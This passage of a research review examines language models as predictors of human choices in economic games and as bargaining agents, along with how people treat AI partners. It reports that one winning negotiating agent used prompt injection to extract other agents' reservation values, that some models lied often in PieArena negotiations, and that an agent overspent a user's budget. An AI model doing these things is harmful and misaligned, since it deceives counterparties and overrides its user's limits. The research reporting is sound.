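| GPT-4o without instructions | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Fitted mixture of agents | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

To test whether the theory mattered, Manning and Horton repeated the fitting with instructions unrelated to strategic reasoning. From a list of historical figures, the procedure gave 89% of the weight to Julius Caesar, and the fit was still poor. A set of agents that each always picked the same number could match the students exactly, but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants. A prompt chosen because it reproduces one famous result may therefore predict poorly when the game changes.

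They then recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The 955 who passed a validation check each played one of four new games, in which players chose a number from 1 to 10 or from 1 to 7. The agents' forecasts were 53 to 73% closer to these people's choices than plain GPT-4o's were, measured by the same divergence. Three of the games had an equivalent in the original study, and in two of those the agents' forecasts were also closer than the Tel Aviv students' choices shifted down by ten. In the basic game, the Prolific participants most often chose 8, whereas the students' results would suggest 7. Even human data from nearly the same game can thus predict a different group's choices imperfectly.

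### A random sample from 883,320 games

Four games chosen by the researchers could happen to suit the method. For a larger test, Manning and Horton defined a family of 883,320 games by varying six features of the original:

- the lowest number a player may choose
- the highest number
- the rule for guaranteed points
- the size of the bonus
- the rule for winning the bonus
- the gap between the two numbers that some bonus rules require

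In one such game, players might each choose a number from 5 to 14 and receive that many points minus two. If their numbers differ by exactly 3, each player gets ten more points. Some bonus rules reward players for matching each other, and others let only one player win the bonus.

The researchers drew 1,500 games at random and registered the design and the agents' answers before collecting any human choices. Their analysis covers 4,249 people in 1,490 games, about three per game. Participants received a fixed fee, and one in a hundred also received a dollar for each point they earned. The agents were the same mixture that Manning and Horton had fitted to the Tel Aviv students months earlier.

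With only three people per game, the researchers could not estimate a human distribution for each one. They scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the choices people actually made:

ratio = exp( average of [ln p(agents) − ln p(benchmark)] )

Here p is the probability each forecast gave to the choice a person made. A ratio of 1.5 means the agents typically gave that choice a probability 1.5 times as high as the benchmark did. Manning and Horton mixed most of the forecasts with 20% random play, because a single choice with a probability of zero would ruin a forecast.

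One benchmark was the Nash equilibrium. Another was the cognitive hierarchy model, in which some players choose at random and the others respond to players who reason fewer steps than they do. The registered plan did not include that comparison, which Manning and Horton added after readers suggested it.

| Benchmark | Ratio in the agents' favor | Games the agents predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 | 71.5% |
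| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 | 64.0% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62.2% |
| Equal probability for every number | 1.22 | – |

The agents beat all four benchmarks, and equal probabilities (the last row) were the hardest to beat. Dividing the other ratios by 1.22 shows that equal probabilities beat plain GPT-4o by a factor of about 1.26, the cognitive hierarchy model by 1.21 and the equilibrium by 1.13. So the two standard theories, at least in this form, predicted these games less well than a forecast that used no theory. In a game with ten options, equal probabilities give every choice 10%, so a ratio of 1.22 means that the agents typically gave the actual choice about 12%.

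This is partly because the scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If an equilibrium predicts a single number out of ten, adding 20% random play gives that number a probability of 82% and each of the others 2%. Whenever a person picks one of the others, the forecast has given that choice only a fifth of the 10% it would get under equal probabilities.

The agents look better by a simpler measure. Their most likely choice matched the human choice in 24% of cases, and one of their three most likely choices matched it in 53%. Random guessing would achieve roughly 9% and 27%, given the number of options in these games.

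### What the new games rule out and what they assume

Manning and Horton's design answers the memorization objection because almost all of these games were new, so GPT-4o could not have learned how people choose in them. The games were also drawn at random, so if a few do appear in the training data, they affect the average only in proportion to their number. Cera Palatsi and colleagues also registered forecasts for games without human results, but had not yet tested those forecasts on people.

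GPT-4o may still have used general information about games from its training data, and the instructions draw on published theory. Neither undermines Manning and Horton's claim, which is only that their agents predict people's choices.

Because the games were drawn at random, the average advantage in the sample also estimates the average over all 883,320 games, including those nobody has played, with a known margin of error. The games don't have to resemble one another for this to work. If the agents did well in some kinds of game and badly in others, the margin of error would be wider.

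The result applies only within this family of games, however, in which two players each choose a number once, on a website, with the rules in plain text. It gives no assurance about a public goods game over ten rounds, or about any single game within the family.

To predict behavior in a new game from behavior in an old one, a researcher has to assume that the same causes drive both. Instructions about steps of reasoning should help in games where people try to outguess each other, but they should help little in a dictator game, where there is nobody to outguess. Manning and Horton accept that theories have no sharp boundaries, and that researchers cannot be sure two games are similar enough, or different enough, for a fair check. They also applied the method to games about dividing money, using instructions about selfishness and dislike of inequality, and report that it again predicted the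 choices of a new sample of people with less error than plain GPT-4o.

Both researchers have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes software for such simulations. The registered design limits how much that interest could have influenced the main comparisons.

### Predicting the effects of survey experiments

The largest test of forecasts of experimental results comes from outside economic games. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 preregistered survey experiments with 119,330 participants in nationally representative US samples. The experiments contain 469 treatment effects, such as the change in people's opinions after they read a particular message.

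The researchers had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition, then subtracted the simulated answers in one condition from those in another to predict the effect. As with Forecaster A in the invented example, if GPT-4 overestimates support for a policy by the same amount in both conditions, the error disappears from the predicted effect.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In an earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 across a slightly different set of 476 effects, and 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished at the end of GPT-4's training. Ashokkumar and colleagues later confirmed that the correlation stayed high for such studies, so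 GPT-4 cannot have relied on memory of those results, although it may have read about similar ones.

The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate. In a commentary on the study, Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology puts them at about twice the real ones. A researcher who used such a forecast to plan an experiment would recruit only about a quarter of the participants needed, because the number required to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size.

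GPT-4 was also less accurate in a second collection of 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many treatments. Its correlations for these 606 effects were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Accuracy may have been lower because treatments within a megastudy often have the same aim and similar effects, which makes them harder to rank than effects from 70 unrelated experiments. For a company or government choosing between versions of one message, the megastudies are probably the better guide to GPT-4's accuracy. Bickley also notes that GPT-4's forecasts and human ones were more accurate combined than alone.

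These experiments only partly resemble economic games. In both, people read a text and respond, and the researcher varies one feature. But a typical survey experiment asks for an opinion or an intention, so no money is at stake for the participant and the answer does not depend on what another player does. The most similar games are the dictator games that differ only in a verb. Forecasting play in the ultimatum or public goods game also requires accounting for what people expect from others, and strategic games were the weakest area in Liu and colleagues' benchmark of published experiments.

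Models may also underestimate effects. In the draft by Capraro and colleagues, the option to take money lowered the average gift by about 47 percentage points among people, but by only 25 in GPT-4's forecasts. This comparison is rough because the games with and without this option come from different experiments. Still, halving the predicted effect, as the survey results would suggest, would have made this forecast worse. Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, likewise found that models provide a good deal of predictive information about some economic variables and much less about others. A correction that works for opinions therefore needs to be tested on games before anyone relies on it there.

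## Bargaining and negotiation with people

To make a good ultimatum offer, an agent only needs to predict one choice, whether the other player will accept. Most real deals take several moves. The other side can make a counteroffer, and each rejection usually reduces what both sides can gain. Buyers and sellers also keep some information private, such as the lowest price a seller would accept, and they can explain, flatter and lie as they talk. An agent that bargains well therefore has to handle people's reactions to its own moves, which are much harder to find in existing human data than single choices.

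### Offers, counteroffers and the cost of delay

In the alternating-offers model, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum. The player who receives a proposal either accepts it, which ends the game, or rejects it and makes the next one. Each rejection multiplies the money's value to each player by that player's discount factor. With a factor of 0.6, 50 points are worth 30 after one rejection and 18 after two.

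Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, ran a three-stage version with 100 points at the University of Osaka. The first player's discount factor was 0.6 and the second player's was 0.4, so waiting hurt the second player more. If both players care only about their own points, backward induction gives the solution:

- **Stage 3:** The first player makes the last proposal and can keep practically all 100 points, which are by then worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36.
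- **Stage 2:** The second player has to offer 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. That leaves 40 points, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16.
- **Stage 1:** The first player offers 16 points and keeps 84, and the second player accepts.

Ariel Rubinstein solved the version without a last stage in 1982. The first player's share is then

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁ × δ₂)

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two discount factors. Here that gives 0.6 / 0.76, or 79%. In both versions the players agree immediately, and a player gets more by being more patient than the other.

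People also tend to agree quickly, but on different terms. When Fu and colleagues had 26 participants bargain with one another for money, the average opening offer was 41.7 points instead of 16. The second player accepted the opening offer in 88% of games, and 8% of games ended without a deal, leaving both players with nothing.

In 11 of 15 rejections, the second player asked for a share worth less than the offer they had just refused. For example, a second player who refuses 35 points and then proposes to keep 73 will receive at most 73 × 0.4 = 29. As in the ultimatum game, the most likely reason is that people dislike unfair splits.

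The average offer is close to the 40% that people offer in ultimatum games, even though the first player's position is different. Fu and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Heggedal and McKay in which changing the discount factors had only small and mixed effects on bargaining. An agent that followed the model and opened with 16 points would probably meet many refusals.

### Three games in GLEE

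Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, built a benchmark from alternating offers and two related games. The current version contains about 80,100 games between 13 language models released in 2024 and 2025, and a separate collection of games between people and a model. The three games are:

- **Bargaining:** Two players divide a sum by alternating offers. Depending on the version, the money keeps between 80 and 100% of its value for a player after each rejection.
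- **Negotiation:** A seller and a buyer take turns naming a price for a product that each values differently. Delay costs nothing.
- **Persuasion:** For 20 rounds, a seller tries to sell products at a fixed price. Only the seller knows whether each product is good. The seller gains from every sale, but the buyer gains only from good products.

Shapira and colleagues created 1,320 versions of their games by varying the sums, the number of rounds, what the players knew about each other and whether they could write freely. The effect of free text depended on the game. In bargaining, it raised efficiency by less than two percentage points. In persuasion, buyers bought 9 to 19 percentage points fewer of the good products when sellers could write freely than when they could send only one of two fixed signals. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a seller can build trust through consistent signals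 because the buyer eventually learns each product's quality, and that free text only adds noise.

GLEE scores each player's own gain and two features of the outcome, efficiency and fairness. In bargaining, efficiency is the total value the two players receive after discounting, as a share of the original sum. Fairness is

fairness = 1 − 4 × (first player's share − 0.5)²

An equal split gets a fairness score of 1, a 60–40 split 0.96 and a 90–10 split 0.36. If the players never agree, both get nothing, so fairness is 1 and efficiency is 0. An agent that refused every offer would therefore get a perfect fairness score.

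In the negotiation game, a trade is efficient if the price lies between the two valuations. Keeping the product is efficient if the seller values it at least as much as the buyer does. Fairness depends on how far the price is from the midpoint of the two valuations, but the formula divides this distance by the general price scale instead of by the gain from the trade. Suppose the scale is $100, the seller values the product at $80, the buyer values it at $120, and they agree on $116. The seller takes $36 of the $40 gain, yet fairness is 1 − 4 × 0.16² = 0.90. The same 90–10 split scores 0.36 in the bargaining game. This leniency may be why average fairness in negotiation differed by at most 2.5 percentage points between the sets of rules that Shapira and colleagues compared.

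In the persuasion game, efficiency is the share of good products the buyer bought, and fairness is the share of bad products the buyer avoided.

### How people did in GLEE

Shapira and colleagues recruited 3,405 players through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They all played against the same model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was cheap to run and had done fairly well against other models. Together, the players played 195 versions of the games. Shapira and colleagues excluded anyone who missed a code word hidden in the instructions or failed a quiz at the end.

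Payments averaged about $0.66 per player and totaled $2,245. Part of this was a bonus that depended on the result, but the sums in the games were mostly imaginary, and a player who divided "$10,000" with the model could expect a bonus of about 15 cents.

The table shows how much more or less people earned than Gemini 1.5 Flash did in the same role, and the range for the other 12 models. The figures come from a regression that adjusts for the version of the game and the opponent.

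| Game and role | People | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first player | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| Bargaining, second player | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| Negotiation, seller | −26.6 | +2.1 to +4.0 |
| Negotiation, buyer | −14.5 | +2.9 to +5.3 |
| Persuasion, seller | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| Persuasion, buyer | +54.8 | +9.7 to +28.3 |

In every role, people did either better than all the models or worse than all of them. Haste may partly explain the poor results in price negotiation. In the full design, 10 of the 16 combinations of valuations leave no price that benefits both sides, so a player who insists on a deal can easily lose money.

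Shapira and colleagues suggest that people are more easily influenced by an opening offer than models are, an effect called anchoring. The correlation between the opening offer and the opener's final earnings was 0.63 when a model opened against a person, but only 0.18 when a person opened against a model. However, an opening offer also determines the final earnings when the other side accepts it immediately, so the higher correlation could just mean that people accepted more opening offers than models did.

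The comparison between people and models is also less direct than it appears in the table. People played only against Gemini 1.5 Flash, while each model played against all 13 models. The regression assumes that a given opponent makes a game easier or harder by the same amount for everyone, but the benchmark's results contradict this. Mistral Large, for example, ranked 11th of 13 overall but was the best first player against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A fairer test would compare people with models using only games against Gemini 1.5 Flash. And since no person played another person, GLEE has no data on how people bargain with each other.

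### GPT-5 against business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stronger model against more skilled people. At the end of a negotiation course, students at an American business school negotiated with GPT-5 in writing for up to six rounds.

The study measures results by the surplus, the total amount the two sides gain from a deal compared with walking away. If a seller has another offer of $100 and the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere for $160, the surplus is $60. A price of $124 gives the seller $24 of it, or 40%.

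| Task | Sessions | Ended in a deal | Students' share of surplus | GPT-5's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a property | 89 | 92.1% | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Job offer with several terms | 55 | 92.7% | 53.8% | 46.2% |

The shares come from smaller subsets of 68 and 40 sessions, which Zhu and colleagues balanced for who spoke first and, in the job task, who played which role. GPT-5's lead on the property price was statistically significant, but the students' small lead on the job offer was not. In the job task, the students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, and GPT-5 had extra software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round.

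The property result may overstate GPT-5's skill because GPT-5 was always the buyer and the student always the seller, and the scenario may have favored buyers. Pairs of students negotiating the same sale would have provided a comparison, but Zhu and colleagues collected games between students only for another job negotiation. In that negotiation, 23 pairs of students achieved an average of 87.4% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 96.0% for two copies of GPT-5 without the extra software and 80.0% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

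In the Osaka experiment, another 26 people bargained with GPT-5.4, whose points benefited nobody. They reached a deal in 98% of 260 games. When GPT-5.4 moved first, it offered 40 points in 128 of 130 games. This is both the usual human offer and the most the second player could earn by refusing (100 × 0.4), so the model may have been imitating people or calculating a safe offer.

As second player, GPT-5.4 refused 20 of the 130 opening offers, and each time its counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had refused. On average it proposed to keep 42 points, worth about 17 after the delay. The same mistake would lose a client money. People made it too, but not every time they refused an offer.

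### A competition between agents

Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested negotiating styles on a far larger scale, but only between AI agents. They invited 278 people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. The resulting 451 agents negotiated with one another 180,098 times. In the final round, they bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract.

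The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how much each set of instructions emphasized warmth and dominance. Warm agents earned more overall because they reached more deals. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the price negotiation and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract negotiations. In contract negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Dominant agents reached fewer deals but got better terms in those they did reach.

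Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, describes a limit to this result in Walsh's MIT Sloan article, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. A side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating however coldly the other side behaves, so warmth may matter less when one side is much stronger.

It is less certain that the same styles work on people. One of the agents that won the most value used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal what they were willing to offer. A person would probably just find such a message odd. The agents' ratings of how satisfied they were with their opponents had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, so they account for about a third of the variation in human satisfaction. Vaccaro and colleagues consider this strong enough to suggest that the findings extend to people, but the correlation supports only the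 ratings, not the effect of warmth on whether a person agrees to a deal.

### Why recorded moves make poor opponents

A researcher can test an agent against recorded human bargaining by putting it in one player's place and replaying the other player's moves. This is quicker to organize than live play, but the recorded player was responding to the person the agent replaced, not to the agent.

Suppose a record contains this game over 100 points, in which a rejection costs each player 10%:

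1. Ana offers Ben 30 points.
2. Ben refuses and proposes 60 for himself and 40 for Ana.
3. Ana accepts and receives 40 × 0.9 = 36.

An agent takes Ana's place and offers 45. In the replay, Ben still refuses and asks for 60, so the agent scores 36 if it accepts. The real Ben might well have accepted 45, which would have left the agent with 55. If the agent instead makes an insulting offer of 5 and then accepts Ben's demand, it gets the same 36 as it did after the fair offer, although the real Ben might have demanded more or refused every further offer.

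The error can also favor the agent. If Ben had accepted an offer of 45 in the original game, a replay that repeated his "yes" would give 95 points to an agent that offered him 5.

Replay works when the human's move cannot depend on the agent's, as in a single round of the beauty contest against recorded players. It also works for a single ultimatum offer if responders stated in advance the minimum they would accept, because the record contains an answer to every possible offer. Collecting answers in advance quickly becomes impractical with more moves. With whole-number offers from 0 to 100, there are 101 possible opening offers and 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations of an offer and a counteroffer, not counting any messages.

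Records from real markets have the same gap. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) points out that transaction logs contain only what happened under one combination of models and rules, not what would have happened under another.

A simulated opponent, usually another language model, does respond to the agent's offers, but it may not respond as a person would. The table compares the three methods.

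| Opponent | Approximate cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed moves | Almost nothing once the records exist | The moves do not respond to the agent |
| Language model | $0.39 per 1,000 price negotiations | Its responses may be unlike people's |
| Live person | $660 per 1,000 games | The participants and stakes may be unlike those in real deals |

Vaccaro and colleagues calculated the second figure for GPT-4o mini, and the third is based on the payments in GLEE. Live play therefore cost about 1,700 times as much, not counting the work of recruiting people. But in GLEE, people's earnings fell outside the range of the models' in every role, so a model is a poor substitute for a person in these games. Simulations can also produce technical errors that look like failed negotiations. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two copies of a model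 bargain freely. About 97% of the attempts ended in a deal, but only after they corrected for deals that their software had failed to recognize.

One problem with live play is that people may bargain differently when they know the other side is a machine. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) examines this by labeling players "Human" or "AI".

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, recommend combining large simulations with small human samples. In its simplest form, the correction is

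corrected result = average in the large simulation + average difference between live and simulated results in the small sample

Suppose an agent earns an average of 52 points in 10,000 simulated negotiations. If it earns 5 points less with people than with simulated opponents in 100 matched cases, its corrected average is 47. The simulation makes this estimate more precise only if its results correlate with the human results across cases. The correction must also be measured separately for each agent. An agent that relied on prompt injection might earn 70 points in the simulation but far less with people, so subtracting 5 points would still leave the estimate far too high.

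### What counts as a good deal

For a client selling a car to a stranger, the obvious measure is the client's own gain, and failed negotiations should be counted as zero. In a hypothetical example, a tough agent wins 55% of the surplus when it reaches a deal but reaches one only 70% of the time, so it averages 38.5%. A friendlier agent wins 45% and reaches a deal 90% of the time, so it averages 40.5%. Counting only completed deals would rank the tough agent higher, even though it gains less for the client on average.

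When the sides negotiate over several terms, they can also increase the total value. A candidate who cares most about salary and an employer who cares most about the starting date can each give way on the other's priority. Joint gain measures how well they do this, but negotiators with similar joint gains can bargain differently. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), people and language models traded colored chips in separate groups. People and GPT-4o both reached 54 to 69% of the best possible total, but the language models made more cautious proposals. Programs built for the game reached 74 to 80% with aggressive proposals that other players often rejected. Joint gain also doesn't show how the surplus is divided. An agent can create a large surplus and leave its client with little of it, as ChatGPT-4 tended to do in the MobLab games.

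The other side's satisfaction matters most when the two will deal with each other again. The prompt-injection agent ranked in the lowest 12% of the competition on this measure. In the PieArena games between models, those that lied more or had a worse reputation than their opponents won a somewhat larger share. Other models judged both. The effects were small, about two percentage points for a typical difference in either measure, and they do not prove that lying caused the gains. But a developer who selected agents only for the share they won could end up with more dishonest ones. Some strong models already lied often by this measure, with a rate of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, compared with 11% for Grok 4.

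Vaccaro and Curhan expect the best style to differ between these goals, so they suggest deciding in advance how much weight to give each one. A company that buys from the same suppliers every year may find it worth paying slightly more to keep them satisfied. For a one-time purchase, the client may put nearly all the weight on price.

Some conditions, such as a user's budget, should not be open to trade-offs. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent whose user wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent negotiated the price down to $900 and bought the phone. A benchmark that measured only the discount would have counted this as a success, even though the agent spent $400 more than the user wanted.

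## How people behave when the other player is a machine

Live negotiations are expensive, so most forecasts of how people will respond to an agent have to come from older records. In nearly all of those records, people played against other people and knew it. People who deal with a deployed agent often know or suspect that it is a machine. If they treat a machine differently than they would a person, the forecast will be wrong even though the records are accurate.

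The "machine penalty" is people's tendency to cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes the penalty as a recurrent finding, but concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

### Five games against ChatGPT

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five two-player games for money (*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*). In some cases ChatGPT made one player's decision. That player still received the earnings, so treating ChatGPT badly cost a person money.

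In the stag hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly. In the coordination game, the players earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. When the use of AI was disclosed, participants made each decision twice, once for the case where the other person decided and once for the case where ChatGPT did.

| Decision | Other person decides | ChatGPT decides |
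|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: chose the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: smallest offer accepted, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All seven differences are statistically significant, but the last one is tiny. Small differences can still matter. In the trust game, a player who sent 2 units got back an average of 2.55 if a person had made the choice and 2.35 if ChatGPT had. The amount returned was only 8% lower, but the sender's profit fell by more than a third, from 0.55 to 0.35.

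ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, so participants who were too cautious to cooperate with it earned 5 units instead of 8. They received no feedback between games and could not discover this, so their choices reflect what they believed about ChatGPT more than how it played. The experiment used a version from January 2023, and people may expect something different from current models. Asking for both decisions side by side may also have encouraged participants to make them differ.

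### What people expect from a language model

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, used the beauty contest to study what people expect of LLM opponents. In this game, the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. At the University of Edinburgh, 72 students played for a £3 prize in groups of three, first against other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. They guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. The share who chose 0, the textbook solution, rose from 4% to 15%.

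Eleven students chose 0 against the models. Six of them said the models could reason their way to 0, and four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. Both models had chosen 50, so any lower number would have beaten them.

Part of the difference may come from practice, because every student played against people first. If the one session of the four that began with this version of the contest is excluded, the gap shrinks from 6 points to about 4 and is no longer significant. The instructions also called the models "advanced", which may have raised expectations. If the result holds, an agent that relies on records of human play to win a beauty contest will guess too high against people who know they are playing a machine.

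### When people do not know

Dvorak and colleagues also ran a version in which players could hand their decision to ChatGPT without the other player finding out. Participants expected this, and they delegated 41% of decisions. Yet they treated a partner who might be using ChatGPT much as they treated a known human. An index of how far their choices raised the players' earnings was 0.71 when they didn't know whether ChatGPT was deciding and 0.69 when they knew a human was.

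People could rarely have identified the machine from its choices alone. A separate group of 647 raters saw pairs of decisions, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and did better than chance at telling them apart only in the prisoner's dilemma, where 56% of their answers were correct. When they also saw written reasons for the choices, they beat chance in every game except the coordination game, so an agent that talks is more likely to be recognized as a machine.

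The old records may therefore suit an agent that people cannot identify as AI, but developers cannot always hide that an agent is AI. Dvorak and colleagues point to the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act, and note that losses in their experiment were largest when the use of AI was disclosed.

### When other people may be using AI

An agent can also influence a game without playing it. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested whether people change their behavior when others in their group may ask an AI for advice. In April 2026 they ran an online experiment with 241 participants from the University of Bonn's subject pool, in three treatments:

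- **No AI:** 81 people could not use AI and knew that nobody else in their group could.
- **Others may use AI:** 80 people could not use AI, but learned that the ban might not cover everyone in their group.
- **Own AI:** 80 people could use AI and learned that some others might not be able to. This treatment made the statement to the previous group true.

Everyone played the public goods game once in groups of four, with the usual payoffs. They then played a weakest-link game, in which each member divides 20 hours between a private and a joint project:

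earnings = 20 − own hours in the joint project + 1.6 × the smallest number of hours any member put in

If all four players put in 20 hours, each earns 32. If one puts in nothing while the other three put in 20, that player earns 20 and the others earn nothing. A selfish player does best by matching the lowest contribution among the others, so the group's success depends more on players' confidence that the others will contribute than on their generosity.

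Atella-Suri and Kube found that contributions in the public goods game and effort in the weakest-link game both fell when AI advice was possible. They had expected contributions to fall because participants would think of AI users as calculating. But they had expected effort to rise, since a calculating player can see that everyone gains from high effort in the weakest-link game.

| | No AI | Others may use AI |
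|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the public fund, out of 20 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Hours in the weakest-link game, out of 20 | 12.6 | 10.4 |
| Conditional cooperators | 73% | 80% |
| Free-riders | 12% | 13% |
| Players who matched others' effort | 85% | 86% |
| Contribution expected from others | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Contribution that others would call appropriate | 8.6 | 6.6 |

Contributions were 22% lower and effort 18% lower. The 95% confidence interval for each drop, calculated from the published standard deviations, runs from about 0 to 4.4 units, so either true drop could be negligible or twice as large as measured.

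Using the method of Fischbacher and colleagues, Atella-Suri and Kube found that the shares of player types barely changed when partners might use AI. However, participants in that situation responded less strongly to the others' contributions, adding about 0.14 fewer tokens for each extra token the others gave. A benchmark that only counted types would not detect this difference.

Participants expected only slightly lower contributions from others, and the difference was not significant. Their estimate of what others would consider appropriate fell by two tokens. They also felt less close to group members who might use AI. They seem to have felt less obliged to contribute, but they answered these questions after choosing and may have adjusted their answers to fit their choices.

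The rules denied participants in the "others may use AI" treatment a tool that others might have. Resentment of that rule could also lower contributions, whatever the tool was. A control group told that others might consult a friend would help separate this resentment from a reaction to AI itself.

People who suspect that someone using AI will act selfishly may be right or wrong, depending on the model. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked for advice on the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing in 95 of 100 attempts. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing everything in 54 attempts and nothing in 43.

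### Why the studies disagree

Uncertainty about whether AI was involved lowered cooperation in the Bonn experiment but made no difference in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. One likely reason is that all participants in the latter could hand decisions to ChatGPT, while those in Bonn could not use AI. Dvorak and colleagues also used a version of ChatGPT from three years before the Bonn experiment, and Bonn's smaller sample makes a chance result more likely.

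Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no effect in a public goods game either. Their 236 participants played ten rounds in groups of three people and one simple program, labeled as either a human or an AI. The label changed contributions by less than 5% of the endowment, compared with a drop of about 11% in Bonn. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not individual contributions. The researchers think this weakened the label's effect, because nobody could blame or credit the AI for a particular contribution. Repetition may also matter, because players in Bonn chose once, with only a description of the group to go on, while players who have seen several totals can respond to them.

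Conversation can also remove the penalty. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% if they could chat once before each game. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than other participants did with a person. No human pairs played without chat, so the experiment cannot show whether the penalty returns when people can't talk.

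Participants cooperated at similar rates with a person and with GPT-5.2 but used different strategies. Against a person, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move and was used by an estimated 40% of participants. The estimate for tit-for-tat against GPT-5.2 was zero, and the most common strategy there was to always cooperate. An agent that predicts retaliation from records of people playing each other might therefore overestimate how often people will retaliate against it. The estimated shares are uncertain because players defected so rarely that the strategies seldom led to different choices.

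How much people cooperate with a machine also depends on how the machine behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 1,152 people, who exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. One kind of agent always cooperated, one was mostly selfish and one balanced its own interest against the common interest. When people knew they were facing a machine, only the balanced agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did. People often promised to cooperate with the fully cooperative agents and then defected.

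Differences in how the games paired players may explain why this seems to conflict with the high cooperation that GPT-5.2 achieved. Anwar and Georgalos kept the same partners together for several rounds, so participants who exploited GPT-5.2 risked punishment, a risk that was absent when participants met a new agent every round.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 146 studies in which artificial and human partners performed equally well. People were less generous towards machines, for example in dictator games, and felt less bound by moral standards. Their trusting behavior and their play in strategic games did not differ significantly between machine and human partners. The trust result disagrees with the 12-point drop that Dvorak and colleagues found. But the pooled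 studies date from 2003 to 2024 and include robots and simple programs, so their average may not apply to a language model that decides on a person's behalf.

### How researchers measure norms with payment

People may treat a machine differently because they hold it to different standards. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured these standards with a method that Krupka and Weber introduced in 2013. In the dictator game, it works as follows:

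1. A participant reads about a person, or a language model acting for a person, who divides £10.
2. The participant rates each of the 11 possible gifts, from £0 to £10, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate".
3. The researchers pick one gift at random and pay an extra £0.50 if the participant's rating matches the most common one in the same condition.

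The payment rewards people for knowing what others think. A participant who sees nothing wrong with keeping all £10 still earns more by reporting disapproval if most others do. But any answer pays if enough people give it, so participants may settle on an obvious one. The results can also differ from private opinion. In the Bonn treatment without AI, participants on average considered a contribution of 7.3 tokens appropriate but expected others to say 8.6.

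Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how appropriate different gifts in the dictator game were. Participants rated an equal split most appropriate, whether a person or a language model made it. But they rated eight of the 11 gifts lower when a model made them, by at most about a third of a step on the four-point scale. The equal split was one of the eight, so participants were probably objecting in part to letting a machine decide at all.

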